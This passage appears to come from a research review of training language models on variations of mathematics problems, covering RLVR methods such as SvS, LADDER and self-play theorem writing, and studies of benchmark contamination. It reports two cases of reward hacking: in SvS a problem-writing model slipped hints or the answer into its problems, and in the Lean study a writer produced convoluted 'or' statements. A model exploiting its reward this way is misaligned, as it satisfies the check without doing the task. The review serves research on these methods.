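Two projects from 2023 did test for transfer, by training on variations of one mathematics benchmark and testing on another. They used the benchmarks' training questions as seeds, and their models are now very old. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to write further solutions to the original questions, paraphrases of those questions and, as in *ReverseMath*, backward questions that ask for one of the original numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B.

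| Training data | GSM8K seeds: GSM8K score | GSM8K seeds: MATH score | MATH seeds: MATH score | MATH seeds: GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 41.6 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 13.8 |
| More solutions | 59.6 | 4.4 | 12.9 | 28.4 |
| Paraphrases | 59.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 30.4 |
| More solutions, paraphrases and backward questions | 64.4 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 34.6 |

Training on variations of GSM8K's school word problems raised the score on MATH's competition problems only from 3.0% to 5.7%, whereas training on variations of MATH problems raised the GSM8K score by nearly 21 points. This difference makes sense, because MATH covers seven subjects and its solutions often include the kind of arithmetic that GSM8K tests, while GSM8K's problems don't cover subjects such as number theory.

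Most of that 21-point gain didn't depend on varying the questions. More solutions to the original MATH questions alone raised the GSM8K score from 13.8% to 28.4%. The full set raised it to 34.6%, but that set was also about twice as large, so the extra six points can't be credited to variation alone. A comparison on GSM8K itself added equal amounts of each type of data. After 80,000 solutions to the original questions, another 20,000 added only 0.1 points, while 20,000 paraphrases added 0.4 and 20,000 backward questions added 2.3 or 2.6, depending on their format. Backward questions require different steps from the originals, which may be why they helped more than paraphrases.

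Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *MuggleMath*, were more pessimistic about transfer. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 change each question in five ways: by changing the numbers, introducing fractions or percentages, combining concepts, adding a condition, or making the problem more complex. This worked very well on GSM8K, the benchmark that supplied the original questions, where about 30,000 new questions raised LLaMA-2-7B's score from 41.6% to 57.0%. Within the range they tested, each doubling of the number of new questions added about 6.8 points, close to an earlier estimate of 6.6 points for doubling the number of human-written questions. More complex problems helped most when there were few examples, and a mixture of all five types did best with more data.

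Training on GSM8K variations brought only marginal gains on MATH, and Li and colleagues concluded the same about training on MATH variations and testing on GSM8K. When they compared embeddings, the new GSM8K questions were very close to the old ones and far from the MATH questions. The variations had only added more questions of the same kind, and Li and colleagues concluded that developers need a wider range of original questions.

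This appears to contradict the 21-point gain that Yu and colleagues found from MATH to GSM8K. The two teams used different variations, which may explain part of the disagreement, but they may also have judged similar results by different standards. In *MetaMath*, a model trained on 155,000 examples built from MATH scored 34.6% on GSM8K, while one trained on GSM8K's 7,473 original questions scored 41.6%. The gain was therefore large compared with the starting point, but it fell short of what a few thousand relevant questions could achieve.

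### Small edits that change the answer

Researchers had a related dispute about smaller language models that classify text. These models often rely on incidental clues, such as an actor's name that appears mostly in favourable film reviews. To discourage this, Kaushik and colleagues paid people in 2019 to edit examples just enough to change the correct label, such as by changing "a gripping plot" to "a tedious plot". The result, called counterfactually augmented data, resembles plan-breaking variations because most of the text stays the same but the old answer is no longer correct.

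Adding such edits helps models with unfamiliar data, but it may not help more than adding ordinary examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models generalised better with the edited examples than with the original examples alone, but a similar number of new, unedited examples worked just as well. The improvement went along with more varied word sequences in the training data. The edited examples could also make models less robust on cases designed to be difficult. If writing a new example takes people about as long as editing an old one, there is no obvious reason to prefer editing.

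Most of the experiments on variations show that a model does better after training on thousands of extra examples, but they don't test whether the same number of unrelated problems would have helped more. Variations need to help more than new problems to be worth using, unless new problems are scarce, as they are for very hard questions. In that case, variations only need to be better than having no extra training material.

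Larger edits may work better than minimal ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to make freer changes to film reviews. Classifiers trained on the edited reviews did better on most tests with unfamiliar data than classifiers trained on the human edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. The human edits gave better results when the test also consisted of human edits, perhaps because the training and test examples were so alike.

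## Reinforcement learning on variations a model writes itself

Xie, Gao and colleagues saw less memorisation on logic puzzles with RLVR than with supervised fine-tuning. But a model trained on a small, fixed set of problems tends to settle on solutions that already work and stop trying others.

### Why a fixed set of problems stalls

Most of the studies in this area use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each correct attempt earns a reward of 1. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

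advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.3 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.8. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

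When the set of problems is fixed, the model solves more and more of them in all eight attempts. Liang and colleagues argue that it also produces a narrower range of solutions, because repeating a remembered solution is an easy way to earn the reward. They track this with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. As entropy approaches zero, the attempts become nearly identical, and the model has little chance of finding a better method.

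Average accuracy can hide this loss of variety. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Two models can both have a Pass@1 of 50% on a two-problem test if the first solves each problem half the time and the second always solves one problem and never the other. With 32 attempts at each problem, the first model scores almost 100% and the second still scores 50%. Only the first model can learn more from training on these problems, because it sometimes fails them but also produces correct answers that training can reinforce.

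Liang and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. After ordinary RLVR, the model beat its original version when each had a few attempts at a problem, but lost when each had many. On the AIME exams, however, ordinary RLVR helped at every number of attempts up to 1,024, so the narrowing of the model's answers doesn't always outweigh what it learns.

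They also compared training on 12,000 MATH problems with training on the same problems plus 36,000 rewordings from *MetaMath*. Entropy fell more slowly with the rewordings. When they replaced the rewordings with new ones after 300 steps, entropy began to rise and Pass@32 improved. The set with rewordings had four times as many problems, so we can't tell from this comparison whether rewordings work better than unrelated problems would.

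### Writing new problems from correct solutions

Liang and colleagues then had the model supply its own fresh problems throughout training. Their method, SvS (short for "self-play with variational problem synthesis"), works as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts at each problem in a batch.
2. A program selects the problems that the model solved between one and four times.
3. For each correct solution to a selected problem, the model writes eight variations. The prompt contains the solution but not the original problem, and asks for a problem that would plausibly lead to that solution.
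4. The model makes eight attempts at each variation, and the program marks them against the original problem's answer.
5. The model trains on its attempts at the original problems, its attempts at the variations, and its work as a problem writer.

Because each new problem reuses the original's answer, nobody has to solve it to mark the model's attempts. But as with other surface variations, a memorised answer still earns the reward, so SvS is a better test of whether new wording keeps a model exploring than of premise 2.

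At first, the model was rewarded for writing a variation whenever at least one of its attempts to solve it gave the original answer. It learned to exploit this by putting generous hints, or even the answer itself, into the problem. For example, a variation of the Emil problem might include the ages of his father (43) and brother (7), leaving only the total to be found. Liang and colleagues therefore changed the rule so that a variation earns a reward only if the model solves it between one and five times out of eight, which excludes problems that are too easy because they give away the answer.

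Here is how one batch might go, with invented solve rates:

| Original problem | Correct attempts | Used to train solving? | Used to write variations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | No | No |
| B | 6 of 8 | Yes | No |
| C | 3 of 8 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0 of 8 | No | No |

Problem C has three correct solutions, which lead to 24 variations and 192 further attempts. The eight variations from one of those solutions might turn out like this:

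| Attempts that give the original answer | Number of variations | Used to train solving? | Reward for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 2 | No | 0 |
| 7 of 8 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 5, 3 and 1 of 8 | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 0 of 8 | 2 | No | 0 |

The two variations that the model never solved may be too hard, or the model may have changed the problem so that its answer is different. The program can't distinguish these cases, so it discards both variations. It can also keep a bad variation. If a rewording of the Emil problem has the answer 46, but the model misreads it once and answers 50, which matches the original answer, the program counts that mistake as a success and trains the model on it.

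### What the new problems added

Liang and colleagues tested SvS on models with 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters and on 12 mathematics benchmarks. Trained with SvS on MATH problems, the three models scored an average of 2.9, 2.4 and 2.5 points higher than with ordinary RLVR. The largest gains on AIME came when the 32-billion-parameter model trained on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 problems with whole-number answers. Its Pass@32 was 70.8% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on AIME 2025, 18.3 and 22.8 points above ordinary RLVR. Its Pass@1 was 10.5 points higher on both.

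AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gains in Pass@32 amount to five or six problems for one year and seven for the other. Pass@32 also magnifies small improvements on hard problems. By the formula above, if a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 2% to 5% per attempt, its Pass@32 on that problem rises from 48% to 81%.

SvS gives the model many more attempts per step than ordinary RLVR does, which could explain some of the difference. Liang and colleagues checked this with three other training runs. The scores below are averages over six sets of competition problems.

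| Training on DAPO-17k | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 22.5 | 44.6 |
| Ordinary RLVR, continued for longer | 24.6 | 46.3 |
| Extra attempts at the half-solved problems | 21.7 | 50.9 |
| SvS with easier seed problems | 22.8 | 42.8 |
| SvS | 27.9 | 53.1 |

Extra attempts at the same half-solved problems, without any variations, produced about three quarters of the gain in Pass@32. But they didn't improve Pass@1, where SvS was clearly ahead of every alternative. The team used AIME scores to choose which version of each model to report. This probably inflates all five results, but it gives SvS no obvious advantage over the others.

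The gains count as transfer, because the AIME papers are neither variations of the training problems nor part of the same dataset. But the gains didn't extend to all mathematics. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, Pass@32 was lower after SvS than after ordinary RLVR, by 3.7 points on the easier half and 1.6 points on the harder half. On MATH-500, where many answers are expressions or fractions, Pass@1 was 75.6% after SvS and 87.0% after ordinary RLVR. Liang and colleagues think the model had become too used to whole-number answers. When they added 8,000 problems with other kinds of answer to the training set, the MATH-500 score rose to 88.6%. They don't report an ordinary RLVR run on the enlarged set, so we can't tell how much of that recovery was due to SvS.

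Practice at writing problems seems to have limited this damage. In a run that kept only a fifth of the problem-writing examples, the model did about as well on tests with whole-number answers but worse on the others. The effect outside mathematics was slight. Across nine tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming, the original model averaged 73.4%, the one trained with ordinary RLVR 73.0%, and the one trained with SvS 73.8%.

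### Variations with new answers

*Question Begets Question* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) trained a small mathematics model from 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on variations whose answers differed from those of the original questions. The originals were 1,005 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the variations and supplied their answers, but the small model saw only the questions and whether it had answered them correctly.

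GPT-5-mini had to choose from five kinds of structural change and could not change only the numbers. It could change the quantity to be found, reverse the problem, add a constraint, sum over several cases, or move the problem to a setting where the same idea works differently. For example, one question is how many zeros 100! ends with in base 10, and the answer is 24. A variation uses base 12, where the solver must count factors of both 2 and 3, and the answer is 48.

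The team tested the model on the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, which are too recent for it to have seen.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 9.5 |
| The same, then RLVR on the 1,005 original problems | 11.5 |
| The same, then RLVR on about 5,000 ordinary variations | 12.1 |
| Imitation, then RLVR on 6,000 structured variations in random order | 14.4 |
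| Imitation, then RLVR on the same 6,000 variations in their original order | 16.5 |

The ordinary variations came from a simple request for five new problems that use similar techniques. While the model trained on them, its average reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.54, but its score on the new AIME papers hardly changed. This result is one of the clearest failures of premise 3, and Bao and colleagues attribute it partly to a lack of variety. By one measure, a typical family of ordinary variations was equivalent to 1.25 distinct problems, compared with 1.59 for a family of structured ones.

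The random-order run also stopped improving, at about step 2,100 of 3,000, even though it used each problem only once. Repeating problems therefore can't be the only reason RLVR stalls.

The original order worked better because GPT-5-mini had written the problems in 20 rounds, each time varying problems that the model being trained could by then solve in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. When Bao and colleagues started from problems it solved only 1 to 7 times, the final score was 11.4%, no better than after training on the original problems.

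This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who got the best results from seeds the model solved at most half the time. The results may differ because the two methods vary problems in different ways. Rewording a problem leaves it about as hard as before, while summing over five cases or adding a constraint can make it harder, so a seed the model solves 75% of the time may lead to variations it solves 50% of the time. Both methods would then train on moderately difficult problems. The models also differ greatly in size and strength, and neither team tried the other's variations.

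The evidence for the best method is weak. Its advantage over random order is about two points, or little more than one problem out of 60. The reported margins of error come from testing each trained model three times, so they don't account for random variation between training runs.

Bao and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 0% to 5.3% on 499 older AIME problems that the model had never solved and the curriculum never used as seeds. But the earlier imitation stage included worked solutions to at least 457 of these problems. The starting score was also zero partly because the team picked problems the model had failed in all 16 attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 72% of the time.

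### Easier versions of unsolved problems

If the model never solves a problem, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. SvS can't write variations of that problem either, because it starts from a correct solution. One way round this is to have the model practise on easier related problems.

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) did this with integrals. A model wrote simpler versions of each integral, then simpler versions of those, down to three levels. A program marked each proposed solution by comparing it with numerical estimates of the integral around five random points. This check doesn't need a known answer, so it works for any integral a model might write.

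The experiment used 110 integrals, 10 for training and 100 for testing, all too hard for the original model, Llama 3.2 3B. With reinforcement learning on the 10 integrals alone, test accuracy never exceeded 3% and soon fell to zero. With about 500 variations of each, it rose from 1% to 82%. Five of the 5,000 variations exactly matched test integrals, far too few to explain the gain. But others may have been close to test integrals, and all the problems call for the same skill. The result shows that practice on variations can teach a model to integrate, but not whether it helps with anything else.

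The model often misjudged difficulty. In one example from the paper, it offers x²/(x⁴ + 1) as an easier version of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1). The original simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), which has a standard integral, while the variation takes much more work to integrate. About 8% of the variations were effectively unsolvable, but these did little harm beyond wasting computation because the model earned no reward on them.

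*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to formal proofs. It used 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. One copy of a seven-billion-parameter model, the solver, tries to prove the theorems. For each theorem still unproved, a second copy writes a simpler related one for the solver to practise on. A third copy, the guide, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity.

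The writer's reward for a theorem is the guide's score multiplied by the share of the solver's attempts that fail. If the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 times the guide's score. The writer gets no reward for theorems that the solver never proves or for the easiest 30%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the theorems unproved after 4 million attempts. The new method proved almost 10% of these, but the comparison favours the new method, because it had 8 million attempts and the team chose these theorems because ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to prove them. Bailey and colleagues provide better evidence by fitting curves to the results, from which they estimate that the new method would eventually prove 7% more of the theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning. The new method passed the estimated limit of ordinary reinforcement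 learning within 80 rounds.

The writer's theorems helped only when it was shown an unproved theorem as a target. Without one, it still wrote plenty of suitably difficult theorems, but the solver did no better on the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Removing the guide had a smaller effect, lowering the estimated limit from 67.1% to 65.5%. But without the guide, the writer learned to exploit its reward by producing long, convoluted statements. Over 80% of its theorems ended in alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. SvS had the opposite problem, with variations that were too easy, but in both cases the model learned to satisfy the reward rule without writing good problems.

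The study measured success by how many of the 3,323 targets the solver proved, and the solver trained on those targets as well as on variations of them. So the results show that practice on easier versions can make a particular hard problem solvable, but not whether the solver became better at other theorems.

### Practising for one problem without its answer

Some systems do this kind of training after they receive the test question. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof, which also writes its proofs in Lean, attempted that year's contest. It wrote variations of the contest problems, proved some, and trained on those proofs until it could prove the original. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion system solved the geometry problem. Some solutions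 took up to three days, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

The AlphaProof announcement doesn't separate the effect of the variations from the effect of the system's earlier training on millions of problems. According to Bailey and colleagues, AlphaProof used a fixed Gemini model to write the variations. They tried a fixed writer in their own experiment and found that the solver soon learned to solve every problem the writer produced. The solver still did better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

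Simonds and Yoshiyama used a similar method on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a contest with 20 integrals. Training on variations of earlier exams had already raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 50% to 73%. For each integral it still got wrong, the model wrote about 800 variations, trained on them for up to 100 steps, and returned to its earlier state before the next question. The score rose to 90%, which is three or four more integrals. They counted an integral as solved if the model got it right at any point during this practice, so the figure isn't comparable with a score from one attempt per question. But giving the model 100 attempts at each integral without this practice helped less. The practice didn't improve the score of a model that hadn't trained on the earlier exams.

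Practising on these variations doesn't leak an answer in the way that contamination can. AlphaProof started with the problem statement, as the contestants did, and drew all its practice problems from that statement and what it already knew. Proving an easier variation can suggest a useful step, but the system still has to find the rest of the proof. If the checker accepts the final proof, it is valid however the system prepared.

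This depends on where the variations and rewards come from. If a model that had already seen the solution wrote the variations, it could pass on the key steps through the easier problems it chose. SvS wouldn't be safe to use on a live test either, because its rewards depend on the seed problem's answer. Even without a leak, the result measures what a system can do after days of practice for one problem, not how often the original model would solve problems like it.

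*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on test questions without an answer key or a proof checker. The model answers each question 32 times and treats its most common answer as correct. It then rewords the question and trains on both versions. Qwen3-4B's average on four benchmarks rose from about 32% to about 62%. An existing method that also trains on the most common answer, but doesn't reword the questions, reached 54%, so the rewording added roughly a quarter of the gain.

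A majority vote can also teach the model to repeat its most common mistake. Bai and colleagues reduce this risk by rewording a question only if between 12.5% and 87.5% of the answers to it agree, which also excludes questions that are too easy. The scores come from the questions the model had practised on, so they are weak evidence that it would do better on other questions.

### Public and private tests in physics

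*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* tests more cleanly how far gains reach. Its training problems came from a list of topics, so they aren't variations of particular seeds, but the study shows what RLVR on machine-written problems can teach. The answer to each problem is a Python function, and a program compares the function's output with that of a reference solution.

The model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on about 1,000 problems from the easiest of three difficulty levels. The figures below are estimates of Pass@1.

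| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New easy problems | 39.4 | 54.1 |
| Medium problems | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Hard problems | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Problems adapted from textbooks and courses | 8.8 | 14.4 |
| Problems adapted from research papers | 19.1 | 25.0 |
| TPBench (private) | 25.7 | 31.4 |

Leaked answers probably weren't the main cause of the gains, since the model improved about as much on TPBench as on the two public sets. It also improved in areas of physics outside quantum field theory. On TPBench, however, Pass@5 rose by only 0.8 points, so the model mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

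The team also trained the model to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions to the easy problems. It then did better on new easy problems, at 58.4%, but gained only 3.3 points on TPBench and 1.3 and 0.4 points on the two public sets. RLVR therefore carried over better than imitation, at least for this model. RLVR did little to improve another model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which the team suspects was already too highly optimised.

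As with SvS, the problem writer sometimes revealed too much. Each problem came with notes on conventions, such as the choice of signs, and some notes gave away part of the solution. The team noticed this only after training. When they corrected the notes in the easy test problems, the trained model's score fell from about 60% to 54%. The table uses the corrected version.

### When a problem needs another method

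Two studies from 2025 examined how far the gains from RLVR extend. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 problem generators, trained Qwen models on the generated problems, and tested them on problems that went beyond the training problems in three different ways.

The smallest step was a harder version of the same task, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on eight-sided ones. Training helped noticeably here, although less as the problems became more complex. Combining two skills the model had practised separately was more difficult, and the gains were limited. For example, after training on common divisors of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

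The model improved little or not at all on problems that call for a new method. In one training problem, it counts the five-letter words that can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which it can do by listing cases. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases soon becomes unmanageable as n grows. A quicker method is to start with the 3ⁿ words that an unlimited supply of letters would allow, then subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times, since those are the only ones that the limited supply rules out. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 for five-letter words.

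*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a similar limit in programming tasks. Its models coped well with changed parameters and, unlike Sun and colleagues' models, could also combine skills. But their scores stayed close to zero on tasks that needed a different kind of solution.

These failures may be due as much to the training problems as to RLVR, and adding plan-breaking variations might help. For problems like the word count, a program can find the answers to small cases by brute force, so nobody would need to know the shortcut in advance.

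## Variations of problems the model has already memorised

Premise 4 holds that variations teach solution steps even if the seed problem has leaked. Whether they do may depend on how much of the seed problem the model has memorised. If the baker's question was on one web page among trillions of tokens of pretraining data, the model has probably memorised none of it, and a version with 9 trays of 15 rolls is as useful as a version of any other problem. If the pretraining data included hundreds of copies, the model may output "22" whenever a problem mentions the baker, and training on the new version has to overcome that tendency.

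Most experiments on contamination train a model on exact copies of a problem and measure how well it does on the original. They don't test training on variations, whether of memorised problems or unfamiliar ones. Variations could teach a model something general even if exact copies don't. They could also work when the original problem is unfamiliar but fail when the model has already memorised it.

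### Exact copies of a benchmark

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web pages mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 problems with worked solutions. Their paper, *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, is a later version of *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. The copies replaced web text, so models of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

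Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test problems scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. The team then altered the problems, either by rewording them or by changing only the numbers. No model trained on up to 316 copies solved more than 0.04% of either version, the same as models trained on none. The models failed even on the reworded problems, whose answers were unchanged, because they had tied each solution to the exact text of the problem.

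Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the correct solutions and estimated how low it would go with unlimited computing power. Without copies, the estimate was 3.59, meaning the model gives a typical token of the solution a probability of about 3%. With 316 copies, it was 0.035, or a probability of about 97%. Nearly all the models trained with a single copy had a loss below 3.59, which no amount of training without copies would achieve if the fitted curve holds that far. Yet models with one copy still solved almost none of the problems, so a much better fit to the test text does not necessarily produce a higher score.

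Recitation also breaks down easily. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. If a model has a 99% chance of picking each correct token, it recites a 100-token solution perfectly 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. At temperature 1, the largest model trained with 316 copies followed this pattern, losing about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400.

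These models were far too small for competition mathematics. Without copies they solved almost no MATH problems, so when their scores fell to the baseline, they fell almost to zero. The experiment shows that exact copies can give a model an excellent score without any mathematical ability. It can't show whether memorising a solution would help a model that already knows some algebra solve the same problem with different numbers. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned much larger Qwen models on exact copies with worked solutions, the models improved on unseen murder mysteries.

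### Fine-tuning a contaminated model on fresh problems

Schaeffer and colleagues next fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This lowered the test loss of models that had been trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set. It made no difference at ten copies and raised the loss above ten.

The heavily contaminated models were forgetting the test solutions, but they were also learning. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on renumbered test problems, which the models had never seen, in 14 of 17 conditions. The largest drop was 2.8, which makes each correct token about 16 times as probable on average. A developer who looked only at the original test would have concluded that fine-tuning had done harm.

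This is encouraging for premise 4, because memorising a benchmark didn't stop most of the models from learning from new problems. But the new problems weren't variations of the memorised ones. The result also concerns how well the models predicted each part of a correct solution given the parts before it, which is much easier than writing a solution. It also doesn't show whether the contaminated models learned as much as clean ones.

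### Why many leaked problems fade

In these experiments, 100 copies of the test set made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest's. Accidental leaks usually make up a far smaller share. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so it would take over 200,000 copies to fill 2% of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to train *K2-Horizon*.

Training on more fresh text weakens the effect of leaked test data. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new web pages. The extra text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of contaminated ones. The loss began to rise at 32 copies of the test data for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model. This difference may be partly because the team gave larger models more text in proportion to their size.

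In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in models with one and eight billion parameters. They inserted up to 256 copies of test questions and other passages into the training data. Models remembered the same passages less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion, and they could forget passages that appeared only early in training. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025) estimates that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training.

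Dilution helps explain why leaked tests raise scores dramatically in some studies and hardly at all in others. *The Contamination Paradox* (2025) proposes that memorisation depends on a model's capacity and on its incentive, meaning how much memorising the test would reduce its total training loss. The incentive depends on the "dose", the test's share of the training data. Five copies of a test can be a large dose in a small experiment and a negligible one in a commercial model's training data, although a larger model also has more capacity to memorise a small dose.

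Many leaked problems are therefore probably no different, for training purposes, from problems the model has never seen, so varying them raises no special difficulty. But developers can't infer this from an ordinary test score, because a leak's effect on the score can disappear and later return.

### Leaks that return after further training

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued pretraining Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion more tokens. In one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply at first, but by the end of pretraining they were about the same as those of models trained without the test sets.

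The team then trained both versions on the benchmarks' own training questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The gap reopened, with the contaminated versions finishing 2 to 4 points ahead on the leaked benchmarks in all but one reported case. Supervised fine-tuning usually produced a wider gap than GRPO.

The two methods differed more on other tests, including GSM-Plus, which consists of edited GSM8K questions. The contaminated models had therefore seen the originals. Supervised fine-tuning gave these models no further advantage on GSM-Plus. GRPO did, although the gain was smaller than on GSM8K itself, and the same was true for HumanEval. In the larger models, GRPO made the advantage about as large on GSM-Plus as on GSM8K. So reinforcement learning may help a model use leaked problems to solve variations of them, which is close to what premise 4 requires.

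However, the effects are small given how few questions the tests contain. If two models each solve about 60% of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 3.7 points by the team's own formula. For HumanEval's 164 problems, it is about 11 points. These margins don't include chance differences between training runs. The agreement across several models is better evidence than any single gap.

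Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the wider gains came partly from the quality of the leaked material and from its format, which matched the test's. A fairer comparison would give the clean models five copies of new questions in the same format. The later training also used ordinary GSM8K questions, so the study shows how leaked problems affect later learning but not what happens when a developer varies those problems.

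### Gains from random rewards

RLVR can raise a score without teaching the model anything. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

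The team then trained the Qwen model with random rewards, so wrong attempts were as likely to be rewarded as right ones. Its MATH-500 score still rose, while Llama's did not. To check whether leaked questions were responsible, the team generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Random rewards didn't reliably improve Qwen's performance on these, but correct rewards did, and Qwen eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Having memorised much of MATH-500 didn't prevent it from learning on fresh problems.

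Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to a limit that GRPO puts on each update. In their example, the limit takes effect once a token's probability has risen by 20%. A token that starts at 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but one that starts at 0.85 never reaches it, because its probability would have to rise to 1.02. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce outputs that were already very likely, including memorised answers.

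Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the internal workings of the same Qwen model after training with misleading rewards. On MATH-500, the trained model assigned higher probability to the answers but lower probability to the text of the questions. They traced the recall of answers to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular neurons there. They did not find this pattern in Llama.

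Two other teams dispute that contamination explains the gains. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained models on tasks where they found no sign of a leak. These included Operation, a set of questions about newly defined mathematical operations, and SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles that were very hard for the models. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | MATH-500 | Operation | SynLogic |
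|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 |
| Rewards for correct format only | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 |
| Correct rewards on one repeated problem | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 |
| Correct rewards on the full training set | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 |

Random rewards nearly doubled the score on Operation. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that such rewards work when a model is already good at a task, whether or not the test has leaked. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. They also argue that GRPO's limit on updates provides no useful learning signal itself, but makes the model's choices less varied, which helps only in some conditions.

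These replies show that the effect can occur without leaked questions, but leaks may still matter on MATH-500, where a Qwen model can recite over half the questions. On either account, random rewards bring out something the model already had. A developer who trains on variations and reports a gain on a leaked benchmark should therefore compare it with the gain from random rewards. In the table, correct rewards on the full training set beat random ones by only 13.5 points on MATH-500, but by 28.8 on Operation and 32.4 on SynLogic.

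The run with one repeated problem shows how little exact repetition can teach. It made a good gain on MATH-500, but random rewards alone account for about two thirds of that gain, and it made no gain on SynLogic. The model had never solved the repeated logic puzzle, so GRPO had no correct attempt to reinforce. When the team instead repeated a puzzle the model sometimes solved, the model improved on puzzles of the same type but not on others.

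Bao and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on structured variations of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. Given the first 60% of each question, the model could complete six of the 30 from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025. It had therefore probably memorised some of the seeds, yet training on the variations improved its score on the 2025 and 2026 papers. This is some of the most direct support for premise 4, but Bao and colleagues didn't separate memorised seeds from the rest, so the gain could have come entirely from variations of seeds the model hadn't memorised.

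### How memories could help or get in the way

A model can memorise an answer and still retain the method for working it out. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised wrong answers to some of their training problems. The models still calculated the correct intermediate results and replaced them with the memorised answer only in later layers. When recall failed, they gave the correct answer. Training on variations might therefore only need to weaken the recall of memorised answers.

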